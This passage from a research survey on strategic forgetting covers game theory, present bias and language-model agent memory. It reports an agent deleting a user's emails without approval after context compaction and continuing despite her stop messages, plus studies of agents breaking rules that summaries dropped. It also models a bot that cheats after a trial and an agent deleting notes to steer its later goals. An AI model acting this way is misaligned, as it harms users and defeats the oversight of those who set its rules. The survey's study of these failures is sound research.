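This conclusion seems hasty. If ordinary dealers give in immediately, only stubborn ones haggle for long. The tourist doesn't know how long he has been at the stall, but if he counts moments as the absent-minded driver counts exits, he should suspect that he is facing a stubborn dealer. He would then do better to pay \$10,000 than to leave without a carpet, and a dealer who foresaw this would have a reason to wait.

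Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, analyses a simpler game more carefully. In each round before a deadline, a proposer suggests one of two deals, and a respondent accepts or refuses. Suppose there are two rounds and delay doesn't reduce the payoffs. The proposer's favourite deal is worth 10 to her and 4 to the respondent, the other deal is worth 4 to her and 10 to him, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If he can count the rounds, he will accept either deal in the last one, so she gets her favourite deal immediately.

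If he can't tell the rounds apart, that outcome is still an equilibrium, but there are others. In one, she offers his favourite deal at once, because he would refuse hers. In another, he accepts her favourite deal 40% of the time. She offers it in the first round and, if he refuses, switches to his favourite with probability 4/9 in the second. His average payoff rises from 4 to 4.8 and hers falls from 10 to 6.4. Absent-mindedness can therefore strengthen his position, but in this last equilibrium the talks fail one time in five.

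Wittbrodt also proves that the respondent behaves exactly like someone who chose one rule in advance for the whole negotiation. A union committee with a fixed mandate could get the same advantage without forgetting anything, if the other side knows about the mandate. The effect weakens when the proposer can make very small concessions, and it disappears when the players are impatient and the proposer ignores past offers.

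Sometimes forgetting helps only if a whole group does it. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a gang kills shopkeepers who offer it too little money, so that later ones will pay more. A shopkeeper who forgets alone gains nothing, because the gang would still kill him to scare the others. If all the shopkeepers forget, and the gang sees them do it, a killing no longer earns it a reputation. There is then an equilibrium in which they offer little and the gang accepts.

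### Restoring memory can hurt everyone

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, compare games in which a player forgets with versions in which the player remembers everything it once knew. In their example, Alice considers letting an investment bot, Bobble, manage her money after a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, it gets nothing and she receives a little compensation. If it behaves throughout, it gets 2 and she gets 1. If it behaves in the trial and then steals her money, it gets 3 and she gets nothing. She can also decline the trial and keep a small sum, $\varepsilon$.

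Suppose Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over. Like the absent-minded driver, it has to use one rule at both points. If it behaves with probability $p$ each time and Alice trusts it, its expected payoff is

$$2p^2+3p(1-p)=3p-p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=1$. Bobble therefore always behaves, and Alice can trust it. With perfect recall, Bobble would behave in the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice foresees this and walks away. Bobble's payoff falls from 2 to 0 and hers from 1 to $\varepsilon$, which can be as small as one likes.

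If Bobble could choose its own memory and Alice could inspect the choice, Bobble would choose to forget. Like the pharmacist, a bot that secretly kept a log of the trial would do better than an honest one.

The damage depends on Alice's reaction. For an agent on its own, the baseline result still holds, and Berker and colleagues show that restoring recall can greatly raise the best payoff. An agent that has to go left five times and then right five times always succeeds if it can keep count. If its memory resets after each step, its best option is to toss a coin every time, which succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Recall can still harm a lone agent that settles for a stable plan instead of the best one. In one of their games, the only stable plan without recall earns 1, while recall adds a second stable plan that earns almost nothing.

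### Forgetting for the sake of privacy

People may also withhold information because they fear what a system will do with it later. European data protection law already gives them a "right to be forgotten". The medical AI that screens blood donors needs to forget the donors it rejects.

Tewolde and colleagues turned this into a family of search problems for the benchmark they used to compare algorithms. The agent has a network of candidates linked by similarity, in which the suitable ones form connected groups. It picks one candidate at a time and scores for each different suitable one it finds. It remembers picking suitable candidates but forgets having made the other picks at all, because a list of unsuitable people would itself be sensitive. One version resembles the game Battleship, with a player who remembers hits and forgets misses. The player can use known hits to decide where to look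 next, but may waste turns on squares it has already tried.

Forgetting can make the system less likely to find a donor. Suppose exactly one of four people is a suitable donor and the system can perform four examinations. If it remembers whom it has rejected, it is certain to find the donor. If it forgets, its best rule is to pick at random each time, and it succeeds with probability $1-(3/4)^4$, or about 68%.

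In the benchmark, forgetting is a rule the agent must follow, and candidates don't decide whether to come forward. It therefore measures what the agent loses by forgetting but not what it gains. In the small case, forgetting is worthwhile if a system that remembered would scare off the suitable donor more than 32% of the time. As with the pharmacist, candidates have to believe that the deletion is real. The deletion also has to be thorough. If a clinic erases its rejections but keeps its appointment book and its list of accepted donors, anyone can compare the two to find out whom it turned down.

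## Forgetting as a commitment towards one's own later self

The pharmacist gains by forgetting because her forgetting changes how her customer behaves. An agent may also want to forget something in order to change its own later behaviour. If it expects to want something different tomorrow, its later self is in effect another player, whose choices depend on what it remembers. The baseline result does not apply in this case because it assumes that the agent's goal stays fixed.

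### Present bias

The best-studied conflict of this kind comes from present bias, which means giving extra weight to the immediate moment. Economists usually model it by counting today's payoff in full and multiplying all later payoffs by a factor $\beta$ below 1, in addition to ordinary discounting by a factor $\delta$ per period:

$$u_0+\beta\,(\delta u_1+\delta^2u_2+\cdots).$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8 and there is no other discounting, so $\delta=1$. Filling in a form takes a woman 6 units of effort on the day she does it and brings her 10 units of benefit the day after. On Sunday, the plan to do it on Monday is worth $0.8\times(10-6)$, or 3.2, because the effort and the benefit both lie in the future. On Monday the effort is immediate, so filling in the form that day is worth only $0.8\times10-6$, or 2. Waiting until Tuesday now seems to be worth 3.2, so she puts it off.

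Economists treat such a person as a series of selves, one for each day, who play a game against each other. Each self controls only its own action and has to predict what its successors will do. The selves have different payoffs, since each would like a later one to do the work, whereas the two agents Gilboa used to replace the absent-minded driver have the same payoffs. A naive person expects her later selves to be free of the bias, while a sophisticated person knows they will share it.

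### Choosing not to find out

An agent can influence its later self by limiting what that self will know. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) study an agent that consumes something with an unknown effect on its future welfare. It can learn about the effect freely, but it can't commit itself to future choices. They show that the agent may rationally stop learning before it knows the effect. For example, a smoker who overestimates the health risk may avoid finding out the true risk, because a reassuring answer would lead her to smoke more in future than she now wants.

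Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, explain the mechanism using a task that may fail. Suppose attempting the task tomorrow lowers utility by 6 that day and, if it succeeds, raises utility by 10 a day later. Today's self wants tomorrow's self to attempt it if the chance of success is above 60%. Tomorrow's self will attempt it only if the chance is above 75%, because she weights the later benefit by 0.8 and $0.8\times10\times0.75=6$. If she learns that the chance is between 60% and 75%, she won't attempt the task, even though today's self wants her to.

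Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. If she doesn't find out which, she goes by the average of 80%, attempts the task and gains 2 on average. If she finds out, she gives up when the chance is 70% and gains 3 when it is 90%, for an average of 1.5, so she is better off not knowing. These gains leave out the factor of 0.8 that today's self applies to all future payoffs.

Ignorance can also lead her to attempt tasks that she should avoid. If the possible chances were 55% and 100%, she would gain 1.75 on average without the information and 2 with it. If they were 50% and 90%, the average of 70% would be too low for her to attempt the task, so she would gain nothing without the information and 1.5 on average with it. Ignorance therefore helps only if she would attempt the task without the information, and the information would do more harm by discouraging worthwhile attempts than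 good by preventing poor ones. Without present bias, both selves would use the same cut-off and ignorance could never help.

Bénabou and Tirole suggest that the same motive may explain why some people drink before an exam or take on tasks that are far too hard. Failure then reveals little about their ability. Confident people have more to lose from a result that reflects their ability, although they are also less likely to get a bad one.

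In the one-off example, tomorrow's self would like to learn the chance of success before deciding, so the plan works only if that self can't find out. Carrillo and Mariotti's agent can learn in every period and still declines, because its later selves will know whatever the current one learns. Carrillo and Mariotti find that every self is better off in these equilibria than in the one where the agent learns everything.

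However, people don't always avoid information for strategic reasons. In *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, Christensen and Murooka (2019) show that a person may keep putting off learning about her own self-control even when learning is free and would help her.

### A poor memory in place of a deadline

Carrillo and Mariotti's agent avoids acquiring information. Ericson (2014), in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, considers someone who already knows about a task but may forget it. Each day she can do the task or wait. If she remembers it today, she will remember it tomorrow with probability $\rho$, and once she forgets it, she never remembers it again.

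Take the form that costs 6 and brings 10. A naive person expects to do it tomorrow if she remembers. If she thinks the chance of remembering is $\hat\rho$, waiting seems to be worth $0.8\times\hat\rho\times(10-6)$, or $3.2\hat\rho$. Acting now is worth 2. She therefore acts at once if

$$\hat\rho<\frac{2}{3.2}=0.625.$$

If she has a perfect memory and knows it, she waits, then faces the same choice the next day and waits again. Without a deadline, she never fills in the form. Someone who expects to forget fills it in immediately and gains 4, calculated without the bias. With a deadline, the procrastinator fills it in on the last day if she still remembers it.

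Her choice depends on how good she thinks her memory is, not on how good it really is. Someone who is forgetful but doesn't know it puts the form off and then forgets it. Such overconfidence seems to be common. In an earlier experiment of Ericson's, people's choices implied that they thought they had at least a 75% chance of remembering to claim a payment, but only about half claimed it. Robert Letzler and Joshua Tasoff found that people expected to claim about 80% of rebates but claimed only about 30%.

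A sophisticated person knows that tomorrow's self will be tempted to wait as well. If her chance of remembering is above 0.625, she would wait if she were sure that tomorrow's self would act, but she would act now if she were sure that no later self would. In the equilibrium that Ericson emphasises, she acts with a fixed probability on each day that she remembers, chosen so that acting and waiting are equally attractive. In this example, the probability is

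$$\pi=\frac{5}{3}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

| Chance of remembering until the next day | Chance of acting on a day when she remembers | Chance that she ever does the form | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 100% | 100% | 4.00 |
| 80% | 42% | 78% | 3.13 |
| 90% | 19% | 69% | 2.78 |
| 99% | 2% | 63% | 2.53 |

Suppose her chance of remembering is 80% and someone offers her a free reminder service that would raise it to 90%. She should refuse, because the service would make waiting safer, so she would wait more and her expected payoff would fall from 3.13 to 2.78. But if a friend secretly arranged the same reminders, she would go on acting 42% of the time, and her chance of ever doing the form would rise to 88%. Like the pharmacist, she gains from believing that she will forget, not from forgetting itself.

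She could also follow a cycle, planning to act every third day if her chance of remembering is 80% and every fifth day if it is 90%, so better memory again means a longer delay.

In this example, waiting gains nothing. If the effort required varies from day to day, it may be worth waiting for an easy day, and a good memory makes that safer. Ericson finds that better memory then always helps people without present bias and also helps those with only a little. But it harms biased people who would otherwise nearly always act at once.

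A person may also lack a reminder because she procrastinated about setting one up, so a missing reminder is poor evidence that she wanted to forget. Ericson considers a note that takes some effort to write and guarantees perfect memory afterwards. An unbiased person writes it whenever it is worth more than the effort. With $\beta=0.8$, a naive person writes it only if the effort is below 80% of what the note would be worth to an unbiased person. If the effort is between 80% and 100% of that value, she plans every day to write it tomorrow and never does.

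### What a missing memory reveals

The main objection to commitment by forgetting is that a later self who knows the memory policy can infer what a missing memory means. Suppose someone erases a bad test result so that she will feel confident tomorrow. If she knows that she tends to do this, remembering no bad results won't convince her that there were none. Ericson's procrastinator avoids this problem because once she has forgotten the form, she has no reason to wonder about it.

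Bénabou and Tirole model the problem as a game between two selves. With probability $q$ there is no bad news, and otherwise the earlier self receives some and keeps it with probability $\lambda$. Good news leaves no record of its own. A later self who remembers no bad news should therefore believe that there was none with probability

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-\lambda)}.$$

In *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2001) imagine a population in which two-thirds of people learn that they have low ability, and three-quarters of those forget it. Five-sixths of the population then remember no bad news, but only 40% of that group never received any. Everyone in the group thinks they are better than average, even though they correctly allow for having forgotten. The able ones underestimate themselves, because they can't tell whether they never received bad news or forgot it. Bénabou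 and Tirole compare them to a child whose parents praise everything, and who can therefore never be sure of having really done well.

This self-doubt can make forgetting harmful. Suppose a task has a 90% chance of success without bad news and a 50% chance with it, and the two cases are equally likely. The benefit is still 10 and $\beta$ is still 0.8, but the effort cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and only the later self sees it. After bad news, the earlier self wants the later one to try if the cost is below 5. The later self tries if the cost is below eight times its estimate of the chance of success. The earlier self would therefore like that estimate to be 62.5%, somewhat higher than the true 50%.

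If the later self trusts a clean record completely, erasing the bad news would raise its estimate from 50% to 90%. This is much higher than the earlier self wants, so it keeps the news and the trust is justified. If the later self instead expects bad news to be missing, it takes a clean record to mean a 70% chance. That is closer than the true 50% to the 62.5% the earlier self prefers, so the earlier self erases the news and the distrust is justified. Bénabou and Tirole show that when erasing carries no penalty of its own, both patterns are stable for intermediate degrees of present bias. Only honesty is stable when the bias is weak, and only erasing is stable when it is strong.

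In this example, the honest habit has a higher average payoff than erasing, 2.54 compared with 2.35. Erasing gains 0.03 when there was bad news but loses 0.42 when there was none, because the later self then tries too rarely. Erasing is better only if the cost of trying is rarely high enough for the later self's doubts to stop it. For instance, when the task always cost 6 and the chance of success was either 70% or 90%, an estimate of 80% was always enough to make the later self try.

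Erasing bad news can also be the only stable habit and still make the agent worse off. Suppose the fixed cost is still 6, but the chance of success is 70% four times out of five and 90% otherwise. If she kept all bad news, a clean record would mean a 90% chance, and she would gain 0.6 on average. But she would then want to erase any bad news, because a later self who trusted the clean record would try even when the chance was 70%. Once she always erases, a clean record means only a 74% chance, so she never tries and gains nothing.

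Such a person would benefit from a rule that forced her to remember. Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who immediately wrote down any fact that contradicted his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

### Why an agent may keep every fact

Hagenbach and Koessler (2021), in *Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent*, study a game in which a first self learns a fact and either discloses it to a second self or leaves no record. The first self can't leave a false record. The agent's well-being may depend on its beliefs as well as on the facts and its actions.

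Suppose the fact is a score equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent's well-being equals the second self's estimate of it. If the agent kept only scores above 0.5, the second self would estimate a missing score at 0.25. The agent would then do better to keep scores above 0.25 as well, which would lower the estimate to 0.125, and so on. In equilibrium the agent keeps every score, because the second self would take a missing record to mean a score of 0. Hagenbach and Koessler prove that an equilibrium with full memory exists for several broad types of preference. Such an equilibrium doesn't always exist. For example, an agent that always disliked believing the truth would want to forget whatever it learned.

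Accidental failures change the result. If the agent sometimes fails to store a score that it wanted to keep, a missing record may be innocent. With a failure rate of $f$, the agent deletes every score below

$$\frac{\sqrt f}{1+\sqrt f}.$$

If one record in four fails, the agent deletes scores below 1/3. Even if only one in a hundred fails, it deletes the lowest 9%, so rare accidents can hide much more frequent deletion. The agent gains nothing on average, because the second self's estimates still average 0.5. It gains by hiding low scores, but loses as much when good scores go missing by accident and the second self suspects that low ones were deleted.

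When a mistaken belief would also lead to a bad decision, the agent may keep very low scores as well as high ones and delete only those in between.

The two selves in this game have the same preferences, and the agent hides facts only because it cares about its beliefs. If its payoff depended only on facts and actions, it would have no reason to hide anything, and full memory would be an equilibrium even with accidents. A present-biased agent has a different reason to delete facts, but its later self can draw the same inferences.

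Suppose the agent in the earlier task, which costs 6 and is equally likely to have a 70% or 90% chance of success, can now record either figure. It tries to keep every record of 90% and deletes every record of 70%. If recording never fails, the later self infers 70% from a missing record and gives up, so the deletion achieves nothing. If recording fails at least one time in three, a missing record implies an average chance of at least 75%, the minimum at which the later self will try.

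### When forgetting still works as a commitment

Deletion is most likely to work if the agent chooses it before seeing the news and applies it to good and bad news alike. A missing record then carries no information, so the later self relies on its original expectation, which must be favourable enough for it to act. The agent must also be unable to change the policy after seeing the news. Otherwise it will want to save the good news, and a missing record will again suggest that the news was bad.

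Forgetting can also work as a commitment if the agent forgets that there was anything to decide, as Ericson's procrastinator does. A log entry recording that the agent had deleted something would undermine this.

A naive later self makes deletion easier. Hagenbach and Koessler consider a later self that draws no conclusion from a missing record and assumes an average score. The agent in the example would then delete every score below 0.5. Bénabou and Tirole find that a little naivety does not change their main results, and argue that complete naivety is implausible in people, who usually notice their own habits.

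In all these cases, the later self must also have no other way to recover the information. Bénabou and Tirole point out that the later self always values information about whether its effort will pay off, so it has a reason to look for copies.

A later self that correctly infers that something is missing may still be unable to reconstruct it. Suspecting that a test result is missing may be as informative as having a record of it if only two results were possible, but knowing that a password or a detailed method once existed may be of little use.

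### People and other agents

Some of this theory depends on human psychology. The model's form of present bias is a simplified description of how people discount the future. An agent with another design might not share that bias, overestimate its memory, or care about its self-image.

People also have limited control over what they forget. Schooler, in *How Forgetting Aids Homo Ignorans*, describes a woman who could recall her life since the age of eleven in such detail that she called her memory a burden. Most people can avoid reminders of an event, or strengthen other memories connected with the same places and people, but they can't delete the memory itself. Schooler concludes that the best way to stay ignorant of something is never to learn it. An agent that keeps its memory in files can erase an item after reading it, so it can forget selectively in a way that people can only approximate.

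The conflict itself does not depend on psychology. Suppose an agent's payoff function is $U$ now and will be $V$ later. The later self reads a record $m$ and takes the action $a_V(m)$ that it expects to be best according to $V$. The earlier self values the result at

$$\mathbb{E}\,[U(c,a_V(m))],$$

where $c$ stands for the facts. A more informative record cannot lower the best expected value of $V$, but it can lower the expected value of $U$. If $U$ and $V$ are the same, this possibility disappears and the baseline result returns.

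For example, suppose the pump agent cares about both output and wear in the morning but knows that by evening it will care only about output. In the morning it discovers a valve setting that adds 3 to output but causes wear that it counts as a loss of 5. If it keeps a note, the evening self will use the setting, which is a gain of 3 by the evening self's standard and a net loss of 2 by the morning self's. The morning self therefore does better to delete the note. The evening self may guess that such a setting exists, but this won't help unless it can find the setting again.

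In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, every self can benefit from ignorance because each has the same conflict with its successors. Here, deleting the note is rational given the morning self's goal, but it harms the evening self, which loses a useful fact and gains nothing from its ignorance. If a person changed the goal on purpose, the deletion also works against that person.

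## Language-model agents that write, summarise and delete their own memory

An agent that keeps its memory in files could delete a note to influence its own later decisions. Most research on language-model agents has the simpler aim of getting them to remember what they will need.

### Learning what to save

In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) train one model to manage both its working context and a long-term store. They call the system AgeMem. At each step, the model reads its task and context, then either writes text or uses one of six tools. Three tools add, update or delete an entry in the store. The other three change the context by copying in relevant entries from the store, replacing a stretch of text with a summary, or filtering out messages that match a description.

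Each training run has three stages. In the first, the model has a casual conversation that contains some facts, and it can save any of them to a memory store. The software then wipes the context but keeps the store. In the second stage, the model receives irrelevant messages, which it should filter out or summarise. In the third, it gets a question that depends on the facts from the first stage. Because the context was wiped, the model can use those facts only if it saved them, and it has to choose what to save before it sees the question.

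This setup closely matches the write-decision diagram. The facts are the observation, saving is the write decision, the store is the record, and retrieving and answering are the later actions. Wiping the context removes the arrow from the facts to the answer. One model makes all the decisions, but it is not absent-minded, because its input shows which decision it faces.

The reward is mainly a score between 0 and 1 that another language model gives AgeMem's answer. It also increases when AgeMem keeps its context short without losing relevant content, and when it stores useful entries and keeps them up to date. The reward decreases if the context overflows or the conversation takes too many turns.

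The model receives this reward long after it decided what to save. To link the reward to those decisions, the training method runs the same task several times and compares the results. Suppose four runs earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each successful run scores $(1-0.5)/0.5$, or +1, and each failed run scores −1. Every step in a run gets that run's score, including any saves in the first stage. Training then makes steps with positive scores more likely and steps with negative scores less likely. A pointless save in a successful run gets credit too, but it should appear about as often in failed runs, so the credit tends to cancel out. A save that the answer depends on will appear more often in successful runs.

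Yu and colleagues trained two small models only on question answering, then tested them on question answering, household tasks, science experiments, planning problems and navigation, all in text form. The table gives average scores out of 100. Mem0 and A-Mem are existing memory systems; Mem0 extracts and updates facts, and A-Mem links its notes to one another.

| Memory system | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
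|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 44.0 |
| Mem0 | 37.1 | 44.7 |
| A-Mem | 36.8 | 45.7 |
| AgeMem before training | 33.4 | 45.6 |
| AgeMem after training | 42.0 | 54.3 |

Training improved both models on all five benchmarks. On question answering, the tools for the long-term store raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 7.4 points, training added 6.3, and the tools for managing the context added 2.4.

After training, this model saved more entries per task (1.64, up from 0.92) and searched the store less often (1.95 times, down from 2.31). Yu and colleagues think it needed fewer searches because it had stored better entries. It averaged only 0.08 deletions per task. The baseline result helps explain this, since an unneeded entry does little harm to an agent that can ignore it, and AgeMem's reward only discourages clutter.

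### Choosing what to drop

Deletion matters more when storage has a firm limit. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, study this case with a system called OSL-MR. At each step of a long conversation, the system has the records it kept last time and the messages that have arrived since. It must choose which of them to keep within a fixed number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. With their default charges, the reward for one step is

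$$4H+64F-S-12M-6R-6O.$$

Here $S$ is the number of tokens stored, $H$ is the number of needed evidence tokens that the system kept, and $M$ is the number that it dropped. $F$ is 1 if the store contains everything the current question needs and 0 otherwise. $R$ counts the missing tokens that the system can recover from the full history with extra work. $O$ counts the tokens in outdated records that the system used.

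Suppose an agent has a ten-token record. If a question needs only that record, keeping it gains $40+64-10$, or 94, while dropping it and having to recover it loses $120+60$, or 180. If the question doesn't need the record, keeping it loses only 10. When there is room, the record is therefore worth keeping for one more step if the chance of needing it is above about 3.5%. But the limits in the experiments were as low as 32 tokens, so the agent mostly had to choose which records to keep.

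A system could learn directly from this reward, as AgeMem learns from its own. Kang and colleagues decided against this because the reward depends on the whole set of records, so it's unclear which deletion caused a missing answer. They instead train a small neural network on past conversations to predict whether each record will be evidence for the current question. The network's inputs include the record's age and the words it shares with the question. The system then fills the available space with the records the network scores highest.

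Kang and colleagues tested this on two sets of long conversations, with the limit set at 128 tokens for LoCoMo and 256 for LongMemEval. In the table, recall is the share of needed evidence that a method kept, and precision is the share of what it kept that was needed.

| Method | LoCoMo recall | LoCoMo precision | LongMemEval recall | LongMemEval precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest records | 9.8% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
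| Use a language model's importance ratings, with age and relevance | 10.0% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Hand-made scoring formula | 40.1% | 5.1% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| Imitate choices made with the answers known | 46.0% | 12.5% | 47.4% | 22.0% |
| OSL-MR | 56.1% | 20.1% | 61.7% | 38.2% |

OSL-MR also uses the hand-made formula's score as an input. Removing that score lowered recall on LoCoMo only to 55.0%, and precision to 17.0%. The poor result for importance ratings is more informative because it illustrates that a record can describe a memorable event and still be useless for the question at hand.

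The system sees the current question before it decides what to keep, so these scores only partly measure foresight. Kang and colleagues tested foresight more directly in an experiment small enough to calculate the best possible strategy, with six records, nine steps and room for three records. When the same records stayed useful throughout, a method that maximised only the immediate reward was optimal. When demand shifted over time, that method's total reward fell 31.5% short of the optimum because it dropped records just before they became useful. OSL-MR fell 10.1% short and the hand-made formula 11.3%, so most of the improvement came from a sensible scoring rule rather than from learning.

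In the write-decision diagram, OSL-MR chooses only what to keep. It stores messages word for word, and its reward counts storing needed evidence as a success whether or not a model would use that evidence correctly. This removes the problem of interpreting a record. The penalty for outdated records, however, makes sense only if the agent reads its records imperfectly. An agent that read them optimally would discount an old record appropriately, so keeping it would do no harm beyond taking up space.

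Both systems support the prediction that an agent with limited memory should keep what it will need for later decisions, which may not be what seems important or recent. Neither tests forgetting as a commitment, since the goal stays the same throughout each task and nobody changes their behaviour because of what the agent remembers. The only reasons to delete a record are therefore to save space and avoid confusion.

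### Whether the writer and reader learn to work together

When an agent has to learn both how to write and how to read its notes, it can get stuck writing useless notes that it rightly ignores. AgeMem trains both skills together and avoids this outcome, but it starts with a large advantage because a language model can already write sentences that it can later understand. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B saved about one entry per task and searched the store more than twice. AgeMem therefore shows that joint training can improve a way of taking notes that already works, but not that it can help an agent that is stuck with useless notes.

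Rewarding only the final answer seems to be a weak way to teach an agent to write memory entries. When Yu and colleagues removed the extra rewards for good memory management, AgeMem's score for question answering fell from 0.544 to 0.509 and the quality of its entries fell from 0.533 to 0.479. In *CMI-Mem*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect when they added a reward for each note while training a writer for a fixed reader. The reward estimates how much information from the conversation the note adds to the existing notes.

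With a simple store, rewarding correct answers alone raised accuracy on 400 questions from 53.3% to 56.5%. With a richer store, in which notes point back to the original conversation, the same reward lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 53.3%, a difference of seven questions. Rewarding both correct answers and informative notes raised accuracy with the richer store to 68.5%. Rewarding informative notes alone lowered accuracy with the simple store to 45.0%. A writer apparently needs some incentive to record information that the reader has not yet used, and some feedback about which information is useful.

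An agent can also fail to use good notes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, add a second agent that keeps notes on the first agent's work and decides when to send it a reminder. In simulated customer service tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average success rate of 57.5% across three industries without this help. The average rose to 61.5% when it saw all the notes at every step, and to 64.3% when it received only selected reminders.

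On a set of command-line tasks, a smaller model in the reminding role lowered the acting agent's average reward from 0.709 to 0.693 before training and raised it to 0.734 afterwards. Wu and colleagues left the acting agent unchanged and name joint training of the two agents as an open problem. None of these experiments includes a direct test, which would start from notes that the reader ignores and compare training the writer alone, the reader alone, and both.

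### Compaction and repeated work

AgeMem's model can decide when to summarise its context, but in most coding agents the surrounding software decides. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that the software usually waits until the context is 90% to 95% full and then asks the model to summarise its work. The software then starts a new context with the system message, which holds the agent's standing instructions, followed by the summary and a request to continue. The summary is a write decision, but information can also reach the later agent through the system message and any files saved earlier.

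Compaction is often better than letting a session outgrow its context and fail. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports a test on 100 real software-repair tasks, in which compaction raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate in long sessions by 12.3 percentage points.

Salle and colleagues varied how early compaction happened while agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs and trained small models. Starting it at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context, saw its score on the research papers fall from about 0.60 to 0.38. Saving the full history to a file before each compaction did not help any of them.

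Agents that lose their history might become absent-minded and repeat work. *Compaction Traps* (2026), a blog post, describes agents that reread the same files and retry operations that had failed. It attributes a drop from about 6.0 to 4.0 out of 10 on a coding benchmark to this repetition, but it is weak evidence because it doesn't name the benchmark.

Wu and colleagues give better-documented examples. In one task, an agent kept failing to edit a file until the second agent reminded it of a workaround. They also describe agents that see a command fail and later try nearly the same command. But the record of the first attempt may still be in the agent's context, so the agent may have overlooked it rather than lost it, which would not be absent-mindedness.

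Compaction may have done so little damage in the experiments by Salle and colleagues because the agents' work was saved in files. An agent that finds a finished program on disk doesn't need to remember writing it. Forgetting is riskier for actions that leave no file, such as payments. Agents may repeat such an action because they can't tell whether they have already taken it, and these studies did not measure how often this happens.

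### The OpenClaw incident

An agent can also lose an instruction that exists only in its context. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described this happening with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she said she had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she said the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process.

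A screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old emails in bulk while Yue told it to stop. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and was still sending messages at 6:03. She said she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, adds that Yue had used the test inbox for weeks and that she called her decision to trust the agent a "rookie mistake".

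Later accounts shifted the emphasis to the agent ignoring its instructions. Goldman wrote that it had deleted the entire inbox and ignored instructions to ask for confirmation. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the loss of hundreds of emails to the agent ignoring a critical safety rule, without mentioning compaction.

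If Yue is right, the agent no longer had her original instruction, so it is misleading to say the agent "ignored" it. The word fits her later messages better. She sent those while the agent was already deleting emails, so the earlier compaction does not explain why it carried on. The screenshot doesn't show whether the agent received those messages in time to stop.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the first part of her account to test it. They gave an agent a similar instruction and a large inbox, compacted its context at 100,000 tokens, and then told it to continue, but did not authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

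Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because some summaries also described the task as deleting emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it can't confirm what happened on her computer.

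### How often compaction loses a rule

Several groups measured such losses in 2026. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted rules into long conversations and research sessions, and examined coding sessions that already contained rules. Salle and colleagues used programming tasks with three rules against cheating, and separately looked at 269 constraints that real users had given their coding agents. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer report results on safety rules in *The Compaction Cliff* (2026).

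| Study | Material | Share of rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Inserted rules, one compaction | 17% on average |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Rules already in coding sessions, one compaction | 29% with the best method |
| Salle and colleagues | Rules against cheating, first compaction | 69% |
| Salle and colleagues | Rules against cheating, tenth compaction | 36% |
| Salle and colleagues | Constraints from real users, next compaction | 81% |
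| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules, five compactions | 10% |

The rates differ partly because the test materials differ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built many of their long records by joining separate conversations, so an inserted rule may have seemed irrelevant by the end. On one type of record, rule survival rose to about 90% when the record was 10,000 tokens long instead of 100,000. The rates also vary by model. In the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. *What Compaction Destroys*, which summarises the same research as *The Compaction Cliff*, reports 53% survival for Claude Code's compaction with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

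In the real coding sessions, compaction lost 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can look at finished work to recall what it was building, but the work rarely shows what the agent had to avoid. The losses also accumulate, because each new summary draws on the last one and cannot restore a rule that the last one left out.

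Agents may follow rules less reliably as conversations get longer, even without compaction. Gamage (2026) reports in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth. An experiment must therefore hold the rest of the context fixed to show that deletion itself matters.

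In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later made a request that would break it. In a comparison on one model, GLM-5.1, the agent never broke the rule when the rule was in its context, even if the context was long. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

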